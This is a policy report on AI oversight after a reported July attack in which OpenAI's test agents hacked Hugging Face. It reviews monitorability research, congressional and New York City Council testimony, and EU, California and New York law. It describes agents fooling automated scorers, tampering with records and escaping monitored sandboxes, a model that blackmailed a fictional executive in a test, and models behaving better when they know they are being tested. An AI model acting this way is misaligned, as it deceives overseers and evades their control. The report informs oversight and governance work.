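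The speed of AI agents can make them hard to oversee even when their work is easy to understand. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the Zero Energy network in less time than there is between the end of one workday and lunch the next day. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. A company could require a person to approve each step its agents take, but this would remove much of the reason for using them, and its competitors might not do the same.

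### AI that builds its successors

AI models increasingly do the research that produces new AI models. If this research were fully automated, it would be recursive self-improvement. The best outside evidence on how far the automation has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this surprised METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

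Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted version.

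If AI doubles the pace of AI research once, progress continues at the higher speed. Progress keeps accelerating only if the resulting better models speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements and any shortage of chips for experiments. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

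Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has a credible outside group's conclusion but can't check the reasoning behind it. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. A legislature could ask to see the evidence in confidence.

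Automated research would also weaken oversight directly. If AI systems write the training code and safety tests for the next model, a flaw in one model can pass into the next, and fewer people will know the code well enough to find it.

### How much a monitor can see

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a large group of researchers including Mikulik (2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that the opportunity for it might be fragile.

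Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are declining, some faster than they had anticipated. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), includes the main figures and Google DeepMind's acknowledgement that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

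To measure reasoning that models do not write down, AISI had them answer mathematics problems without showing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can't detect a plan that the model can work out without writing it down, so the monitor can rule out less as models get better at this kind of reasoning.

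Improving models seems to make them harder to monitor through their written reasoning, even when developers make no mistakes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a team at OpenAI including Pachocki (2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as pre-training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a network's design also improve unwritten reasoning. Reward training and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The team calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

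In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control over their written reasoning as a safety advantage. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

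AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards off but still refused to try in 64% of its episodes. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of episodes in the weakest one (0.36 × 0.45). A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, succeeded in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

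A developer might penalise a model in training for writing down bad intentions. The model could then learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them, and an inspector who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would think it had improved. Regulators should therefore be careful about rewarding companies for transcripts that show no bad intentions.

### Models that know someone is checking

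Models now commonly show signs of recognising tests. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told they were being monitored.

METR's *Progress Report* (early 2026) stated that AI systems are typically aware of tests and behave better in them. METR was considering highly realistic simulations to address this, but did not know whether they were feasible. It also raised the possibility of studying how companies could investigate troubling behaviour in real use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. A law that relied only on testing before release would miss evidence from real use.

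OpenAI's agents have also tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. Their written reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with it.

### Checks that still work

Mathematics has the strongest method for checking work that nobody understands. Lean, the language OpenAI used for its checked version of the Unique Games proof, makes every step explicit, and a small, well-tested program confirms that each one follows from the last. The program doesn't have to be as capable as the system that found the proof, just as someone can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how AI is also speeding up the translation of ordinary proofs into this form.

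A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. OpenAI also has not translated all of its results into formal language, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of them, repeats the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The bigger limit is that most questions about an AI agent have no formal statement. A programmer can prove that software never writes to a certain file, but nobody has a formal definition of whether an agent did what its user would have wanted.

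AI-assisted review applies to a much wider range of work and can keep pace with it. The precautions OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring complete agent runs, including the written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. AISI considers monitors still useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But in METR's experiments, detection varied with the relative strength of the agent and the model monitoring it, so a company that uses a weak monitor to save money may catch less. Even a strong reviewer may come to adopt the agent's perspective, as the AI investigators of the Hugging Face attack often did.

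What a model writes may be unreliable, so interpretability tools examine the activity inside its neural network. If they worked well, they could reveal a plan that the model never wrote down. In early 2026, METR was exploring the use of one such tool, a probe that reads this activity, to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested. The AI Security Institute cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail.

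## What witnesses have told legislators

Few legislators can judge whether an agent was scheming or whether a monitor would have caught it, so they rely on witnesses. In the US Congress, a committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, invites most of the witnesses, and the minority usually adds one. A House record of one AI hearing, for example, labels one of the three speakers "Minority Witness". Because witnesses are chosen this way, their agreement at a hearing may reflect who invited them rather than what most experts think.

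In 2023, witnesses mostly asked senators to prepare for dangers that nobody had yet seen. By autumn 2026, they were describing an attack that had happened, and they wanted different things.

### From a new agency to a second race

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the Senate in May 2023. Senators discussed a new regulatory agency more than any other idea, according to a news report that techyes reposted. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Later that year, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. One senator welcomed the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to a U.S. Senate transcript.

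Two years later, Altman was asking for less regulation. According to Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he told senators in 2025 that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". He also didn't think the government's standards institute needed to set AI standards, though he conceded that it could help.

The House heard a fuller discussion of losing control of a superintelligence at a session on China. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of that session of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that the United States is in two races. The first is for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it through faster deployment and deregulation. The second is a race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against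 time" because people might lose control of it.

Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test AI systems for loss-of-control and weaponisation risks. He also suggested a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. His prepared text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, was blunter, describing the second race as one that "cannot be won – only survived" and raising the possibility of a treaty.

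Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the same committee about the experiment in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive. He called it "an extreme experimental situation" and said that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked whether, in the version where the executive's life was at stake, the AI had chosen to save itself and essentially kill the human. Clark began to explain that Anthropic deliberately tests its models in extreme cases. "So the answer is yes", said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark replied, "Correct."

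A slide for state legislators on the California State Assembly's website says that frontier AIs tried to escape when told that a new version would replace them. It cites Apollo Research but leaves out that Apollo had instructed the models to pursue a goal at all costs.

The House members took the warnings seriously. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Other members asked about automated AI research and what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its AI systems.

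### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

The Hugging Face attack gave senators something specific to investigate. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Maria Cantwell cited it to argue for federal testing. On 9 September Hawley, who by then chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October. He called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, Deccan Chronicle reports. In a letter dated the same day, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked about related incidents inside OpenAI and called for mandatory independent audits (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

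Hawley's subcommittee then held a hearing called "Rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. The public can check the five witnesses' sworn testimony but not what OpenAI told legislators in private.

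Chris Painter, the president of METR, stayed closest to the evidence. He wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers needed reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing. He described the message board, the attack and the agents' attempts to hide their cheating. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he called the hacking of Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal.

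Painter asked for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and what incidents they cause, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). METR has made more detailed requests outside the hearing. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst incidents, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators of the July attack could not do either with the internal model behind most of it.

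Daniel Kokotajlo made the most alarming case. He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He said humans would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, relying on them to explain what was going on. He feared that if far more capable agents misbehaved as agents had in July, people might not notice until it was too late.

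Kokotajlo's first request was that Congress make companies disclose incident logs, how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research, and information that would help outsiders predict new capabilities, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He compared METR's limited access to a visit to Jurassic Park in which investigators may ask about one death but not about the other dinosaur escapes. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony because, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had OpenAI's consent.

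His second request would directly slow companies down. He said recent estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing power on AI research and development. He proposed cutting this to, for example, 10%, which would free two-fifths of their computing power for customers, safety research and lower prices. The idea has support inside the industry. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

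Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, warned that AI capabilities are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. He wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers with the same access as employees test models throughout development. These evaluations would cover models that a company never sells, such as the one behind most of the July attack. He also asked for stronger monitoring and for human-readable records of models' reasoning. When a senator asked how far away AI was from communicating in a form that humans couldn't clearly interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that it had already happened a year earlier.

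Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that existing consumer-protection law and state negligence and product-liability law might already cover the Hugging Face attack, but only after years of confusing cases. Criminal law fits less well, because hacking offences often require proof of intent and perhaps no human intended the attack. Ohm proposed letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the main federal hacking law. For deaths, physical injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, he suggested strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if nobody can prove that it was careless.

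Liability could make companies more careful about incidents like July's, since the victim is easy to identify and the damage is limited. It would do less to prevent the permanent loss of control that Kokotajlo fears, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no functioning court to order payment. The measures he requests would apply before any harm occurs, but they require the government to act on a forecast.

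### How the senators replied

Hawley preferred liability to the other options and was preparing legislation to impose it. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing. He was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction, but he was deeply worried about cyberattacks by AI agents. He also rejected the companies' request for an antitrust exemption and opposed giving them any role in writing the rules. This is consistent with the distrust of captured agencies he expressed in 2023.

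Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public and doubted that voluntary commitments were enough. The day before, AI executives had signed new commitments that President Trump called "morally binding" at the White House. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting but also raised fraud and harm to children. The senators disagreed, though not exactly along party lines, over whether American restraint would simply give China an advantage.

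Disclosure has moved fastest since then, helped by another incident. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after failing to load the practice form. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose such incidents and appointed an official to design a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The detailed practices that federal agencies published the same month are voluntary.

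### New York's subpoenas and a private briefing

On 5 October all 51 members of the New York City Council met to consider 10 AI bills. The council had subpoenaed two of its three expert witnesses, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. The third, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Coxon told the council humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Coxon added that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully.

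Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He led the work on the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power, but the theorem gives no probability for anything that real companies build, so his estimate can't come from it. Much of his testimony was about human power. He had left Google after it signed a Pentagon deal that, he said, contained no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying".

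Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also gave evidence, and none could put a number on the worst-case risk, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena, and the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over its absence.

The companies may not have a good number to give, though their failure to give one looks evasive. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If so, Coxon's and Turner's numbers are personal judgements. The council might have learned more by asking for things a company can count, such as how many times last year its agents gained access nobody had given them.

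Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont scheduled a closed, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Cotra, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. No AI company was due to speak, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Stan calls Cotra an independent researcher, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) correctly places her at METR. Senators may speak more freely in a closed briefing, but people outside it cannot check what senators heard against the evidence.

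### Checking the testimony

Witnesses often went from describing what happened in July to interpreting it and predicting what would happen by 2028, all within a few sentences. The table separates these claims and compares them with the evidence.

| Claim | Witness | Type | Comparison with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents | Painter | Observed fact | Too low: the investigators' figure was tens of thousands |
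| About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Painter | Observed fact | Matches the investigation |
| METR had six days on site and could investigate only one incident | Kokotajlo | Observed fact | Matches the investigators' account of their access |
| The agents knew the attack was out of scope | Kokotajlo | Observed fact | True of many agents, but not shown for all |
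| The agents "coordinated in secret" | Kokotajlo | Inference | OpenAI took days to notice, but there was little sign of agents hiding from people |
| The attack was an offshoot of a larger goal | Painter | Inference | Well supported, if the goal was to fool the scorer |
| Fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years | Hobbhahn | Forecast | Cannot be checked yet |
| Humanity will probably lose control | Coxon | Forecast | No accepted method produces such a probability |

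The figure of 10,000 comes from Liu's report, so the error may be the reporter's rather than Painter's. The error makes the agents look worse, since 7% of them joined the attack if OpenAI launched 10,000, but at most 3.5% did if it launched 20,000 or more. The basic facts of the attack don't depend on OpenAI's records alone, because Hugging Face did its own reconstruction and found about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

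The "much more ambitious goal" Painter described was to deceive an automated scorer. Without that detail, listeners could mistake it for a plan to gain power.

The phrase "in secret", which Kokotajlo used before the New York council, is more misleading, because the agents were mainly trying to fool software rather than people. Witnesses should be careful about that difference, because it helps distinguish an attempt to take power from an extreme case of cheating.

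Hobbhahn's "Minus 12 months" was based on one OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English and not fully understandable to humans. The July agents mostly wrote clearly enough for investigators to quote them. AISI later found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which supports his broader warning but doesn't show that people can no longer read most models' reasoning.

Accurate numbers can also mislead. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn notes that Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. That is a 17-fold improvement on one task that a computer can score. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic overall was about twice as fast as before. A legislator who heard only about the coding task might think research had sped up far more than it has.

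Clark told the House in June 2025 that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that is now due. Models now match or beat experts in parts of mathematics and programming but remain weak at work that requires judgement. I think the forecast was much closer to the truth than most people expected, but "a country of geniuses" is too vague to mark right or wrong. Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50% chance that research is automated by the end of 2028 is easier to judge because it gives a specific event and date, although people will still argue about what counts as automated.

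### Witnesses with other priorities

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told Hawley's subcommittee that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily inventing new ones. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system directed a human attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette wanted better information-sharing and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack, which would help against both criminals and rogue AI agents.

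Other witnesses have put competition first. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who testified beside Beall, worried that America would "take counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it. David Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (June 2026) covered export controls and American advantage. At a House hearing in September 2025, three witnesses called by Republicans argued that federal law should override state AI rules to stop states from stifling innovation, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025).

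Some harms described to Congress have already affected families. Matthew Raine told senators in September 2025 that ChatGPT had "groomed" his 16-year-old son to take his own life, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. He and his wife are suing OpenAI. A witness at a House hearing in June 2026 was more concerned that the world would come to depend on Chinese models and that AI now writes software faster than people can review it, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript.

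These witnesses give legislators reasons to spend time and money elsewhere, but their arguments don't show that loss of control is unlikely. Summerfield and Thorstad have challenged the evidence for scheming and power-seeking much more directly. Hawley's panel included no critic of that kind, so it is not surprising that, as LaCasse reports, its witnesses mostly agreed that frontier systems would outgrow their developers' ability to control them.

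### What the witnesses stood to gain

Several witnesses disclosed to legislators connections that might affect their views. Kokotajlo said that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Clark introduced himself as a co-founder of Anthropic, which would benefit if Congress adopted his proposal to restrict Chinese rivals' access to chips. Helen Toner told a House subcommittee that she had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she worked, published her testimony. The first page of *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which he gave to the House in June, shows that he runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

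A job title doesn't always reveal a commercial interest. Hobbhahn's Apollo Research evaluates models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and sells Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. A law requiring embedded evaluations and more monitoring could bring Apollo business. Dragos could also gain if utilities had more money for security. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but relied on OpenAI's cooperation.

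Legislators have reason to ask each witness who funds their organisation and whether it would profit from what they recommend. Commercial ties do not make testimony false, and the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for or with the companies that build them. Legislators will have another opportunity to ask on 10 December, when the House Homeland Security Committee is due to hold *Not If, But When*, a hearing on AI, encryption and readiness for a major incident. The first witness listed is the chief executive of Dragos.

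## Rules already in force

Some measures that witnesses have asked Congress for are already law elsewhere. The European Union and California require large AI companies to assess the risk of losing control of their models and to report certain incidents, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies mainly on promises that carry no penalty if broken.

All of these rules are hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. The intrusion was serious, but nobody was hurt, and it came from a company's internal testing rather than a product on sale.

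Whether the laws cover a model depends partly on how many arithmetic operations went into training it. The EU's threshold is 10^25, or 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the threshold in the two American states is ten times higher.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training operations | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
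| Company size | Any | Most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can seek or impose a penalty | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

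For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be less than the company's sales in an hour.

### How the EU defines loss of control

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could spread widely through the EU. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

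The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds detail to the Act's requirements. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

The code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording comes from the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must assess that risk, along with risks from weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

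The code lists power-seeking among the model tendencies that companies should consider when they look for sources of risk, in the same entry as harmful resistance to goal changes. The list also includes "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have. All of these describe the July agents fairly well. However, the code's glossary defines "deception" but not "power-seeking", so each company has to decide what to look for. A company that tests only for resistance to shutdown could miss an agent that collects passwords.

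### What a company must do under the code

A signatory writes a safety framework that states how much risk it will accept and why, and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. It runs lighter tests at chosen points during development. It must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. If the risk is above its own limit, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

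Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests and, where appropriate, access to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The investigators of the July attack had only six days, although they were reconstructing an incident rather than assessing a model for release.

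The weakest part of this system is that the company sets its own limit. The AI Office can argue that the limit is too high, but the burden is on the office to make that case, and it needs staff who understand the subject as well as the company does. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

They also worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would cover too many models. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Any fixed threshold could also miss a dangerous model if a company finds a more efficient way to train.

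### The attack under the EU code

The July attack would count as evidence of a loss-of-control risk under the code, even though people eventually stopped it. OpenAI could shut its agents down, but it was not reliably directing them, and a failure of either ability meets the definition. A company must also assess the risk before any such failure occurs.

Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes cyberattacks, within five days of learning that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the intruders, so its initial report would have been due by 25 July. It would also have had to provide a root-cause analysis and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report.

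The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It does not mention hacking, so OpenAI could argue that the Act itself did not require a report, although the company had signed a code with a deadline for reporting this kind of event.

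### The Commission's first test

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also impose fines.

In October the EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

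Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers a company's own tests

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have therefore disputed whether the Act covers these incidents.

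The Commission also has arguments from the text. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. Signatories of the code also recognise that they should manage risks during development, before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

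These provisions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a company must manage the risks of developing any model it goes on to sell, but has no duties for a model it keeps to itself. In that case, most of the July attack would fall outside the Act, because most of the agents ran on an internal research model. The exemption would protect OpenAI much less for the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol if it was selling that model in the EU at the time.

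The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it probably doesn't cover OpenAI's experiment, in which the agents reached the real world even though OpenAI had meant to keep them sealed off.

Timing is another problem for the Commission. When the attack happened, the companies' duties had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not fine them until about three weeks later. It may find it easier to penalise what a company did from August onwards, such as leaving a known weakness in its risk assessment. It has also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations, which would help to show that the incidents fall within its jurisdiction.

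If the exemption covers a company's research with its own unreleased models, the models closest to recursive self-improvement could run for months before any EU duty applied to them.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

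The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". SB 53 therefore explicitly covers loss of control, but only above a very high threshold of damage. It does not mention power-seeking.

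A company above the revenue threshold must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they raise concerns about a serious danger, which matters when most of the evidence is inside the company.

SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU Act does. Under SB 53, catastrophic risk can come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The company's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the company must send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law would still have covered the model while ExploitGym was running inside OpenAI, provided that the model's training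 had used more than 10^26 operations.

No state official checks a model before release, and SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose. The attorney general can sue if a company fails to publish what the law requires, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, hides a reportable incident or breaks its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. Disputes like this give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

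### Would California have required a report?

The July attack probably shows the biggest weakness in SB 53. Most incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. Loss of control, for example, is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

One reporting requirement applies even without physical harm. A company must report a model that uses deception against it to undermine its controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the company was running a test designed to produce that behaviour.

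The July agents meet part of this definition, because many tried to fool OpenAI's scoring and some altered their own records. ExploitGym was designed to make them hack, but not to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests should not apply.

It is hard to judge whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone who agrees with Cotra that the attack was a major warning would say it did, while someone who accepts OpenAI's description of an outlier scenario might say it did not. The legal duty to report therefore depends on the question that experts most dispute, and the company has to answer it before anyone outside has seen the evidence.

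If the duty applied from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so the public cannot use that law to obtain them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, which will help legislators count incidents but not identify the companies responsible.

A legislature could fix much of this by requiring reports of unauthorised access even when it causes no harm. Aviation regulators already collect reports of near misses so that they can learn from them before a crash happens. The requirement would bring in more reports of trivial events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder, so the law would need a threshold based on what the agent gained access to.

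### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that will take effect is weaker than the one the legislature passed in June 2025. The earlier version prohibited a company from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The amended act dropped the prohibition, took most of its wording from California law, and reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

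Under the amended act, a company will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, which is still a shorter deadline than California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will assess the largest developers and publish yearly reports, so the state will have officials whose main job is to follow these companies. The act is not yet in force.

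The change in definitions would matter for an attack like July's. Under the 2025 version, a safety incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that broke into another company to pass a test would easily fit that description. Under the amended act, as in California, it is unclear whether deception without physical harm is serious enough to report, so a company could decide that there was no incident, and the faster deadline would then be of little use.

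### Federal testing without federal approval

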